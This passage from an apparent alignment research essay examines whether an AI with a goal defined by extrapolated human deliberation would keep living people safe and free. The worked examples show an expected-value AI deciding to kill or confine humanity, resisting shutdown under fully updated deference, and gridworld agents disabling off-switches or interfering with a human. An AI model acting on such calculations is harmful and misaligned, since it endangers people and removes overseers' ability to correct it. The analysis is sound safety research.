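Designers could add a rule that the AI must never kill or injure anyone, whatever it predicts the judges would say. The main difficulty is specifying what counts as an unharmed person. *Eliciting latent knowledge* lists several ways people could look safe on camera when they are not. The camera might be pointed at a moving picture of them, actors might be pretending to be happy, or tiny computers might be controlling some of a person's neurons. Designers can exclude the cases they think of, but if the rule made the AI's goal harder to achieve, the AI would have a reason to look for a case they missed.

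## Can an agent tell early what the extrapolated people would want?

If designers can't write a reliable ban on harm, the safety of living people depends on the AI guessing, from the day it launches, that the extrapolated people would want the living protected. The AI has to guess because it can't run the extrapolated people's deliberation. The quality of its guess is limited by how much of that very long deliberation anyone could foresee, and by whether this AI could foresee it.

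### What people can already guess

People make guesses like this without running any computation. Christiano argued that if people can tell that his deliberators would oppose torture, an equally capable AI can tell too, if necessary by watching people or asking them. He added that this assumes the deliberation works, and works for the reasons people expect. If isolation would drive the deliberators mad, human guesses about their kindness would mislead the AI.

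The argument is strongest for coarse features of the verdict, such as whether the AI may kill living people, and weaker for fine details, such as how to divide a galaxy among people who all want to settle it. Similarly, a forecaster in March can be sure that London will be warmer in July than it was in January, but can't tell whether it will rain on 14 July.

Coarse features may be easier to predict because many different deliberations would lead to the same answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI can imagine 100 equally likely ways the deliberation might go, depending on which colleagues the person creates and which arguments they hear first. If 97 of these end with a wish to keep living people alive, the AI can be 97% confident of that without knowing which of the 100 is accurate. The same 100 might end with 60 different plans for the galaxy, none with a probability above a few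 per cent. The AI would also have far more evidence about killing than about sharing out a galaxy, which nobody has ever done. Laws, religions and novels deal with killing at length, and billions of living people could answer questions about it.

This reasoning can make an AI overconfident if the imagined deliberations share a mistake. For example, they might all assume that the deliberators would keep caring about particular people. If the real deliberators came to care only about total happiness, they could favour replacing the living with happier minds, and all 97 would be wrong. Even the answer to a question as simple as whether to kill people can depend on a subtle question about how to weigh individuals against total happiness.

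Simple questions about freedom can also be hard to answer early. In 1750, a thoughtful Londoner could have guessed that people in 2000 would still forbid murder. Slavery was legal in much of the world, and few would have guessed that governments everywhere would outlaw it by 2000. An AI in its first year may therefore have better grounds for keeping people alive than for leaving them in charge of their own lives.

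### Skill at gaining power without understanding the goal

Christiano replaced his 2012 definition mainly because an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about anything so abstract. This could happen because the AI would get feedback only on the first ability. An AI that misjudges a rival firm or the supply of computer chips loses money and can learn from the loss, but it gets no such feedback when it misunderstands U, the number it is meant to make high.

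To estimate U at all, the AI has to work out that a long string of data in its goal came from a person's brain. It also has to see that the mathematical object defined by the data would think much as that person does, and that facts about living people are therefore evidence about U. If it misses one of these steps, U may seem no more predictable than a far-off digit of π, and the AI could know a great deal about people without treating any of it as relevant to U.

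Christiano had similar doubts in 2012. To draw mathematical conclusions from what it observes, an AI needs some view of where its world comes from, such as that simple laws of nature are more likely than complicated ones. He wasn't sure that an AI with such a complicated goal would take this view. If it did, it might conclude that it was in a simulation, suspect the simulator's motives, and interpret everything it saw differently. He expected that updateless decision theory, in which an agent settles on a policy for every situation in advance, would avoid both problems once someone formulated it properly.

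Language models have eased part of this worry. They learn from human writing, so they absorb a great deal about what people want long before they could take over anything. An AI built on one could also read its designers' explanation of the formula. The AI in the thought experiment where a cryptographic hash replaces the brain data had no such explanation. But it is still uncertain whether an AI that pursues the formula would use this knowledge to interpret it. A model can describe human values well in conversation without connecting them to a mathematical definition in its goal.

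### Estimating the values of the wrong person

An AI could also predict Anna perfectly and still get its goal wrong, if the formula its designers wrote to describe Anna describes something else. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discusses such errors in definitions that use the simplest program matching a person's behaviour. If the universe has a short description, the simplest program might simulate the whole universe and then point to Anna's location. That program would reproduce her behaviour without isolating anything about Anna herself.

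The case is more dangerous if someone with far more computing power is running a simulation of Anna. They could alter her surroundings and so determine what she appears to decide. If the formula identified the simulated Anna, they would control the verdict. Living people who knew the real Anna could answer the AI's questions about her honestly and accurately, but they would be describing someone other than the Anna the formula had identified.

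PreDCA could make a subtler mistake, by finding the right woman but a shallow version of her values. One reader of the proposal compared two utility functions. The first measures happiness by certain chemical states in the brain. The second measures happiness as people would understand it after reflection, which rules out keeping everyone's brain in a vat. An ordinary person's conduct serves both about equally well, so both might have the same score g, say 60. But the chemical version takes fewer bits to state. If it takes 30 and the reflective version takes 50, PreDCA's formula gives them weights of 2^30 and 2^10, and the AI would favour the chemical version by about a million to one. Watching the woman for longer would help only if she did something that served one function much better than the other.

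Watching what people do isn't enough to determine what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Mindermann and Armstrong, considers how to infer what someone wants without knowing how rational they are. A man who loses at chess every week may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at losing, or have no preference and move by habit. All three explanations can predict exactly the same moves, so more games won't decide between them. An observer can't rely on the simplest explanation either, since a badly wrong account of someone's wishes can be about as simple as the right one. They have to assume something about how people go wrong, and observation alone can't supply that assumption.

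Separating a person's wishes from their mistakes matters most for PreDCA, because it infers a utility function from what the person did. The AI only has to predict what the user would write in QACI, or what the deliberators would output in Christiano's design, and it can do either without separating the two.

A defender of inferring values imagined humans meeting intelligent aliens whose values and biases are unlike ours. If the aliens cooperated, thousands of brilliant people studying them for many generations would probably come to understand what they valued. The defender took this as a reason to think that a machine could do the same, just as it could discover a law of physics. This is a plausible argument that an AI could learn people's values eventually, but the people alive when it starts learning would need it to understand them much sooner.

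### When is an estimate good enough?

Even if the AI knows whose deliberation it has to predict, nobody can check its forecast of what a community would conclude after a million years. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check whether it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

A researcher who debated the idea with Christiano thought it worth exploring, but cautioned that exact prediction may be infeasible and that it is hard to define a valid approximation without already having another way to specify the goal. For example, predicting 99% of a deliberator's sentences correctly would be excellent for most purposes, but inadequate if the other 1% included the sentence in which she decides whom to care about.

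Christiano replied that the AI should maximize U given its uncertainty about U, rather than predict the verdict and act on that prediction. He thought this was the right notion of approximation. This avoids having to say how close a single prediction must be, but the AI still needs sensible probabilities for results it can't compute.

Standard probability theory doesn't explain how an agent could estimate early what the extrapolated people would want. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that the theory assumes anyone who knows exactly how a mechanism works also knows what it will produce. That assumption fails for an AI that knows how its goal is defined but hasn't yet worked out what those people would want.

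Soares and Fallenstein report that one group of researchers defined a desirable set of probabilities for such a reasoner to start from, but others then proved that no computer could approximate them.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution based on a stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so if it gives a claim a 50% probability on some day, traders can buy or sell that share for 50 cents. A slow process proves theorems one after another, which gradually shows what the shares are worth.

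Traders look for mistakes in the prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition covers every trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate from day to day.

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a computer can meet this standard by simulating the traders. Their algorithm lists all such strategies, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single firm, with less weight on strategies further down the list. On day n, it chooses prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore can't exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar.

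Many good habits of reasoning follow from this rule. As time goes to infinity, a logical inductor's probabilities become fully consistent with one another. It learns patterns among mathematical claims, often long before it could check the claims directly. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each one a 10% probability of being a 7. If a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the inductor learns this without having to wait for each output.

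The program example gives some reason to hope that an AI will see the broad features of the verdict early. A rule such as "this process never recommends killing people" is like a limit on a program's range of outputs, and a good reasoner could learn that limit while still unsure what the output will be.

But the theory doesn't limit how wrong a logical inductor can be at the start. Suppose the verdict protects living people, but the inductor gives this a probability of only 10%. A trader that can afford to lose $1 buys ten shares at 10 cents each. It can't buy more until someone settles the question, because it might lose the whole dollar. If a proof arrives a billion years later, the trader makes $9. The rule forbids only unlimited profits, so the price could have stayed at 10 cents until then.

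Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's sequence of probabilities would still meet the standard if someone replaced those for any finite number of days, such as the first million, with absurd ones. The people living through the interim period are in those early days, so the standard doesn't guarantee them sensible probabilities.

The results about learning patterns also concern endless sequences of similar claims, such as one claim for each digit of π. An AI with an unresolved goal has only one verdict to estimate, and it may never see the answer. It could build a sequence by studying what people conclude after a day, a month and a year of deliberation. If their conclusions stabilized, that would be useful evidence about the verdict, but the theory doesn't limit how long the AI might take to learn to use it well.

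Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that its properties hold either only in the limit or with poor bounds on how quickly they appear. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A practical AI might learn much faster, but logical induction doesn't guarantee that it would.

### Confident too soon

An early estimate can also be accurate about people's current views but wrong about the views they would hold after reflection. In the British samples surveyed by Schubert and colleagues, 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad without a reminder about the long term, and 50% did after a short one. An AI that had seen only the first result, which came from a little over 200 people, might have been very sure that the true figure was below 30%. Collecting more answers without the reminder would have made the AI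 more confident without moving its estimate closer to 50%.

Reflection also depends on where it takes place. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, which discusses another design for deriving an AI's values from people's, doubted that a person's basic norms determine their moral views. The commenter thought that a person's surroundings matter a great deal, especially the status games they are caught up in. Some of these games may make people want to keep their moral views from changing.

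Christiano's deliberators would live in surroundings unlike anyone's today. A community made up largely of copies of one researcher might start competing to hold the most demanding moral view. An AI that understood the researcher perfectly would still have to predict how such a society would develop. Christiano has suggested that people's preferences about their own preferences conflict, and that the result of reflecting on them depends on the path the reflection takes. If the order of two arguments would change the verdict, data about the researcher on the first day might be consistent with either verdict.

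This is less of a problem if all the paths protect living people, but the AI can't confirm that by looking only at where the paths begin.

### Language models as stand-ins for particular people

Researchers have tested how well current AI can predict a particular person's answers to new questions. They give a language model a lot of information about someone and ask it to answer as that person would. They call such a model a digital twin.

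Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies with 1,784 Americans and their digital twins. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic choices and other subjects. The people and the twins then answered the same new questions, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring algorithms.

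The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. They also measured how strongly the twins' answers correlated with people's answers to the same question, which shows whether the twins could tell who would answer higher than whom. They compared the full twins with models that had less information:

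| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model and all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly nine tenths of the improvement over random choice came from the model's general knowledge of people. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be chance. It also raised the correlation to 0.197, which is still weak. The twins varied less than real people and tended to be too rational.

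An earlier study was more encouraging. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. They scored each twin by dividing its accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers when asked again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the interview-based twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, compared with 0.74 for twins based only on demographics. The interview-based twins scored 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 on economic games.

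Peng and colleagues give some reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The interview data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews had already covered the survey's topics, and the language model's training data may have included well-known surveys. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across all of one person's answers, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across many people's answers to one question. A twin can score well on the first measure by predicting that a person, like nearly everyone, rates honesty above theft, but scoring well on the second requires predicting how one person's answer differs from another's.

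Later work has found similar limits. *Synthetic Personalities* describes research in which post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, made models from several families behave less like people. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which used the same 500 questions as Peng and colleagues, argues that broad information about someone isn't enough for a faithful twin, and develops a way to learn which earlier answers are relevant to each new question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer a personality questionnaire as a particular person would. Many stayed close to the typical person's answers, which gave a low average error without capturing the individual. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

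Knowing what people typically want may be enough to answer the coarse question of whether someone would want strangers killed. It is less useful for a goal based on one unusual user. Schubert and colleagues surveyed people devoted to reducing catastrophic risks, and most of them disagreed with the public about extinction. A model that assumed the typical answer would be wrong about most of them, and designers may well choose a user from this group.

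These results describe language models working from questionnaires and interviews. The AI in Christiano's design would have detailed brain data and would presumably be far more capable, so the twins' weaknesses don't show that it would fail. But a model can be accurate on average and still represent an individual poorly, and designers would need to check for this before they trusted an AI's account of its user.

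### Language models as stand-ins for past populations

If the frozen people lived long ago, nobody can interview them. Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a certain date, partly hoping to recover how people thought then. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. It measures how well each model predicts text by the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte, where lower is better.

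The 1913 model needed 1.235 bits for text from before its cutoff and 1.604 for later text, 30% more. A larger model with a 1930 cutoff needed 41% more. Some of the gap must come from new names and events, and a modern model shows a similar gap on text from after its own cutoff. Still, the results give a mild reason to doubt that an AI could work out how people's ideas would develop from a record of what they thought. The test measures how well a model predicts writing, not how well it identifies what the writers valued.

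*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one adopted the tone of a demographic study and invented contradictory statistics. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, and the first prompt raised the subject, but they show that an AI can learn a past population's prejudices from the text it left behind.

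An AI estimating that population's extrapolated values would have to predict which of these prejudices would survive reflection. The models reproduce the views people held before reflecting. If the AI assumed those views would persist, it might expect the extrapolated values to deny some groups protection, even if long reflection would have removed the hostility.

The written record is an incomplete guide even to the starting point. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can answer as, say, an American fashion writer of the 1870s would. It notes that surviving text is a biased sample of what people did and that training on it may flatten the differences between people. People who couldn't write, or whose papers nobody kept, have little influence on the result.

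*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) had people from two countries talk with either a model of 1930 or a contemporary one, and measured the effect on their beliefs about the past a few minutes later. The experiment tests how such a conversation affects people today. The paper cautions against treating the 1930 model as a person sampled from the past population.

### Predicting considered moral judgements

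Models can predict average moral opinions very well. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. This supports the view that an AI would recognize what most people regard as plainly wrong. But some of the scenarios may have been in the model's training data, and the people's ratings were immediate reactions.

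These studies tested the digital twins against people's answers to ordinary surveys, and the historical models against what people wrote. None measured whether a model could predict someone's considered judgements, the ones they would still hold after learning more and hearing the best objections. A twin could reproduce every answer Anna gives this year and still be wrong about what she would think after a century of argument.

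Deliberative polls would allow a closer test. Researchers could give a model the briefing papers and each participant's answers from before the event, then have it predict their answers afterwards. This would show whether the model predicted the changes of mind or was accurate only because most people keep their opinions. Longer events would show how quickly its accuracy fell as people went on deliberating. For deliberation lasting longer than a human lifetime, there would be no real answers to compare with its predictions.

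## Does acting on an uncertain estimate keep people safe and free?

An AI that can't compute the verdict can still assign probabilities to the possible verdicts. For example, it might give a 95% probability that the extrapolated people would want the living kept safe and free. Whether it then keeps the living safe and free depends on how it uses these probabilities to choose actions.

If it follows the usual rule for a value learner, it takes the action with the highest expected value across the possible verdicts. Let p be the probability of a protective verdict, L the amount by which harming people would make the future worse under that verdict, and G what the AI would gain by harming them. If the other possible verdicts are indifferent to the harm, the AI will leave people alone whenever

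p × L > G

So even near-certainty about a protective verdict may not be enough to keep people safe, because the gain could be larger than the loss, but a small probability can be enough if the loss is much larger than the gain.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that an AI that maximizes expected reward over several possible reward functions acts as if it were certain of their average. Suppose it is 95% sure that killing people lowers the reward by 0.01, and otherwise thinks killing has no effect on the reward. It then behaves like an AI that is certain the reduction is 0.0095. Being unsure doesn't make it more careful unless it expects to learn more later.

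### An example with numbers

Suppose the best future the AI can reach has a value of 1, and the AI gives 95% credence to a protective verdict. Under that verdict, killing everyone now alive would be as bad as losing 1% of the best future, a loss of 0.01. Confining everyone would be a loss of 0.002. The AI gives its other 5% credence to verdicts under which neither act matters. These figures are illustrative. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 from killing everyone and 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0019 from confining them. How much an AI would gain by harming people is a separate question, so the example tries two different gains.

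Suppose harming people would save the AI only a year, because it would no longer have to work around them. The universe is expanding, so each year of delay puts more galaxies out of reach. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the yearly loss at about one part in five billion of everything humanity could ever affect. If the value of the future is proportional to what the AI can reach, saving a year is worth about one part in five billion of that value.

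If free people instead had a 1% chance of ruining the future, perhaps by building a hostile AI that defeats this one, then removing that risk by killing or confining them would be worth 0.01.

| What the AI does, and why | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills people to save a year | 0.0000000002 | 0.0095 | −0.0095 |
| Confines people to save a year | 0.0000000002 | 0.0019 | −0.0019 |
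| Kills people to remove a 1% risk | 0.01 | 0.0095 | +0.0005 |
| Confines people to remove a 1% risk | 0.01 | 0.0019 | +0.0081 |

If only a year is at stake, the AI leaves people alone. Its credence in a protective verdict would have to fall to one in 50 million before killing them broke even, so even a badly mistaken estimate would protect them.

If free people are dangerous, the AI confines them, so they are safe but not free. Killing them would also be better than leaving them free, at any credence short of certainty, because removing the risk is worth as much as the whole loss of 0.01. They survive only because confinement removes the same risk with a fifth of the loss. If confinement removed less than about a quarter of the risk, the AI would kill them instead.

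A stronger wish for liberty would not necessarily help. Suppose the extrapolated people thought confinement worse than death and rated its harm at 0.012. Confining people would then have a negative net value, but killing them would still have a net value of +0.0005, so the AI would kill them. It would leave people free only if the harms of killing and confinement were each rated above about 0.0105.

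People keep more freedom when the AI has milder options. If it could remove nine tenths of the risk just by stopping people from building rival AIs, with a loss of only 0.0001 under the protective verdict, the net value would be about 0.0089, which is more than that of full confinement. Confining people as well would remove the remaining risk of 0.001 but add an expected loss of 0.0018, so the AI would not do it. The danger may also pass. Once no rival could threaten the AI, the reason for confining people would be gone, even if the verdict was still unknown.

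### Verdicts that count every life equally

Under the protective verdict so far, the living have had far more weight than their share of all future lives. Suppose the verdict is instead that every life counts equally, and the best future contains 10^40 lives. The eight billion people alive then make up less than one part in 10^30 of what matters. A year's delay is as bad as losing 2 × 10^30 lives, and the deaths of everyone alive are no worse than a delay of about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. If killing people saved a year, an AI certain of this verdict would kill them just to save that time.

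A little doubt is enough to reverse that. Suppose the AI has 99% credence in counting every life equally and only 1% in the verdict that killing people loses 0.01 in value. The expected loss from killing them is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, about 500,000 times the value of a year, so the AI leaves them alone. On this calculation, people are safe even if the AI doubts that the extrapolated people would protect them, as long as it takes the possibility seriously.

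But the calculation assumes that the best reachable future is worth the same under both verdicts. The AI could instead assume that one present life is worth the same under both. Under the protective verdict, eight billion present lives are worth 1% of the best future, so that future is worth 800 billion present lives. Under the verdict that lives count equally, it is worth 10^40 present lives. A year's delay again loses the equivalent of 2 × 10^30 lives under the second verdict, while killing everyone loses eight billion under the first. When the AI multiplies the loss from delay by 99% and the loss from killing everyone by 1%, the loss from delay is more than 10^22 times as large, so the AI kills everyone.

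Maximizing expected value doesn't determine which scale is right. QACI restricts every score to the range from 0 to 1, which limits how far one possible scoring function can outweigh another. In Christiano's design, the deliberators choose the scale because they output a number, but the AI has to guess which scale they would choose. In PreDCA, multiplying a utility function by a million leaves the score g unchanged, because the same policies still do at least as well as the person did. The AI therefore can't learn from watching the person how to compare one candidate utility function with another.

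### Keeping options open

Option value gives an AI that expects to learn more another reason not to kill people. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the idea in a 1974 paper about developing wild land. Someone who leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but flooding it can't be undone. If they may learn more about the valley's worth in the meantime, flooding it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge, which is a reason to wait even for a person who doesn't mind risk. The same applies to killing, because an AI can wait and still kill later, but it can't bring back people it has killed.

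Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the AI could kill people and replace them with happier minds. It gives 40% credence to a verdict that this would lose 0.01 in value and 60% to a verdict that it would gain 0.01. Replacing people now has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.002. If the AI waits a century and then finds out which verdict is right, it can replace people only if the second one is. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, minus about 0.00000002 for the delay. The AI should wait, even though it thinks the second verdict is probably right.

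Almost everyone alive at launch could live out their life during that century. Their descendants would then face a 60% chance that the AI would kill them. Option value delays the decision but doesn't make the AI more likely to spare people. If the AI didn't expect to learn anything, it would have no reason to wait and would replace people immediately.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a game, similar to the interim period, in which an assistant must act for a while before it learns its true reward function. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner describes the best strategy as balancing the reward the assistant expects in the meantime against its expected ability to pursue a range of possible objectives once it learns the true one. Maximizing expected value is enough to produce this caution, without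 any special aversion to risk.

The game leaves out two features of the interim period that matter to living people. The assistant in the game knows that it will learn its true reward function after a certain time, but an AI with an unresolved goal may never learn what that goal is. The human in the game can communicate but can't change the world, so the assistant never has a reason to restrain them.

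Option value protects freedom much less than it protects life. An AI can release people it has confined, although it can't give them back the years they lost. Free people can also do irreversible things, such as launching a rival AI, so an AI that wants to keep its options open may see their freedom as a threat. Even the protection for life would be weaker if the AI believed it could re-create people from records, since it might then regard killing them as reversible.

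### When people have nothing left to teach

An uncertain AI also has a reason to consult people, because they may know something about its goal that it doesn't. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley have built a research programme around this idea. In their assistance games, an AI tries to maximize a person's utility function, which it doesn't know but learns about from what the person does.

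*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the approach and the main objection to it, gives a deliberately silly example. An AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers each equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off, which suggests that blue paperclips were wrong. If the AI guesses between the other two, it has an even chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half of the possible value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they really want. Being switched off is the best of these choices if people would then achieve more than half of the possible value. With a million possible goals left instead of two, a guess would be almost worthless, and the AI should accept being switched off even if people would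 achieve only a tiny fraction of that value.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that the AI could do better by resisting being switched off, learning everything it can about what people want, and then acting on what it has learned. The institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty makes an AI defer to people only while they can still teach it something worth the effort of finding out. Yudkowsky adds that the AI can stop consulting them before it becomes certain, once it expects no more useful evidence. Because it can predict that this will happen, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown long before then.

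Russell replied that an AI that starts with weak assumptions and learns gradually will act cautiously and ask permission. In the paperclip story, he said, the AI gives zero probability to what people want, and nobody should build it that way. He argued that if an AI's assumptions excluded the true utility function but allowed one that was only 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value. Yudkowsky expected a much larger error. He thought that with any learning rule people currently know how to state, the AI's average guess would end up so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. The explainer suggests that they mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a model of human wishes that it can't correct.

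Living people are in a weaker position when the AI's goal is defined by the wishes of frozen or counterfactual people. In an assistance game, the goal is defined by the wishes of the person who objects, so her objection is direct evidence about it. When the goal depends on someone else's wishes, her objection is only indirect evidence. If the AI came to understand the frozen user better than she did, it would have little to gain by asking her. Its remaining uncertainty would be about the result of a long computation, and more computing power would reduce that uncertainty better than more interviews.

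The AI may also need people to be alive to learn from them, but it may not need them to be free. It could question them in custody or scan their brains. Confining them would lose some evidence, since prisoners don't show how people live and argue when they are free. But an AI that had already observed free people for years might not need more of that evidence.

Still, an AI that stops consulting people doesn't necessarily stop protecting them. If harming people would save only a year, an AI that stays 95% confident that the extrapolated values favor protecting them will never harm them. But they do lose the power to correct the AI. If the formula had identified the wrong person, for instance, people's objections would eventually stop affecting what the AI did, and it would keep pursuing the wrong goal.

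Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a reason to think that an AI might still respect people after it no longer needs to consult them. An AI with a complicated goal has to work out what the goal means, and he argues that it would do so by making its beliefs and aims fit together. Because software can copy and alter itself, the AI would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of its later versions, or of the humans who made it. It would therefore include its makers' aims when working out its own, and then everyone else's, since no sharp line separates its makers from other people either. Petersen put the chance that superintelligent AIs would automatically be ethical in this way at about 30%.

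His argument applies to goals too vague to write down in full, and he allows that it may fail for simple goals that the AI doesn't have to learn. An unresolved goal is hard to estimate but not vague, so an AI that pursued it as written would not need its makers' other aims to fill in missing details.

### Experiments with agents unsure of their reward

Researchers have tested several ways of making an agent cautious when its reward function may be wrong. The best-known experiments, from 2017 to 2020, used gridworlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. These experiments show which rules produce caution in simple settings, but they provide little evidence about how today's far more capable systems would behave.

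In the experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on training maps made of dirt and grass. The robot then crosses new maps where 5% of the squares are lava, which she forgot to include. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through the lava.

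Their robot instead treats what she wrote as evidence about what she wanted. It assumes that the probability of her writing a given reward function is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward that this function would earn on the training maps)

where β represents how good she is at writing reward functions. Since the training maps had no lava, a reward function that penalizes lava would have worked just as well there as one that rewards it. The robot therefore can't tell whether Alice would mind the lava.

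That isn't enough to keep the robot off the lava. If it assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth +1 and −1, the average is 0, so a robot that maximized expected reward would cross the lava whenever that was the shorter way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled reward functions that Alice might have intended and had the robot choose the path that did best under the worst of them. This robot avoided the lava, even in a harder version where it had no lava detector and received each square only as a list of 50 numbers. All the methods performed worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

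Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something good, like a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be the key to doing better. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), lists several ways to make the robot risk-averse, such as planning for the worst case in each state or over a whole path.

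A similar rule would protect living people from an AI that would save only a year by killing them. Killing them would mean a loss of 0.01 under the protective verdict, and that worst case would decide the matter however unlikely the verdict was. But any other verdict on the list could decide the matter in the same way. If, under one of them, ordinary human life contained so much suffering that letting it continue meant a loss of 0.05, the AI would kill everyone to avoid that possibility. The rule doesn't keep people free either. If they had a 1% chance of ruining the future, leaving them free would mean a loss of 0.01 under every verdict, while confining them would mean a loss of at most 0.002, so the AI would confine them.

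The result also depends on the reference point the AI compares its plans with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that without a sensible reference point, arbitrary choices about how to encode the map could change the robot's path. They tried three, and the typical conditions on the training maps worked best. If an AI with an unresolved goal used the world at launch as its reference point, harm to living people would count as a loss, but if it used the best reachable future, every year of delay would count as a loss too.

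Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, took a different approach and penalized an agent for changing what it was able to do. They gave it a set of other goals, chosen at random. For each goal i, Q_i(a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal if it took action a now. The penalty for the action is

Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(doing nothing)|, summed over the random goals.

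The agent maximizes its ordinary reward minus a multiple of this rescaled penalty. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

Turner and colleagues tested whether agents would avoid side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a human or disabling their own off-switch. Five random goals were enough to produce caution. But an agent that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. At the experiment's settings, a simple version of this calculation gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, while a comparison with actually being off would give 250.

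Their penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which expected value doesn't require. If it covered only losses, the agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, because staying on would leave it able to do more. Covering gains could also help protect freedom. An AI that confined everyone in a town would be able to do much more with the town, so the penalty would count against confinement as well as killing. But designers would have to build the penalty into the AI's goal and decide how much weight to give it. The agent in the experiment caused damage when the weight was too low and never finished its task when it was too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since adapted the penalty to coding and text-game agents and used observed failures to adjust its weight. This method wouldn't work if the first failure killed everyone.

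The closest experimental parallel to confinement comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their agent received extra reward for remaining able to carry out whatever task might come next, averaged over many possible tasks. This needs only expected value. In one gridworld, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a human, who would eat it. The other gridworlds tested whether the agent would break a vase or push boxes into places from which it could not recover them. The table gives the average number of times per episode that each agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect:

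| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For possible future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks still possible if the agent does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that valued future tasks avoided every side effect, but it also took the sushi off the belt to stop the human from eating it, because no later task could use the sushi once it was eaten. An AI that tried to keep future tasks possible in the same way would have a reason to prevent anything irreversible that people chose to do, such as cutting down a forest or launching a rocket.

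Krakovna and colleagues addressed this by comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The human would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer gained by saving it. When a neural network approximated the future-task reward, the comparison reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode and left the number of side effects unchanged. They proved that in environments without randomness, the comparison removes the incentive to interfere, and left other environments to later work.

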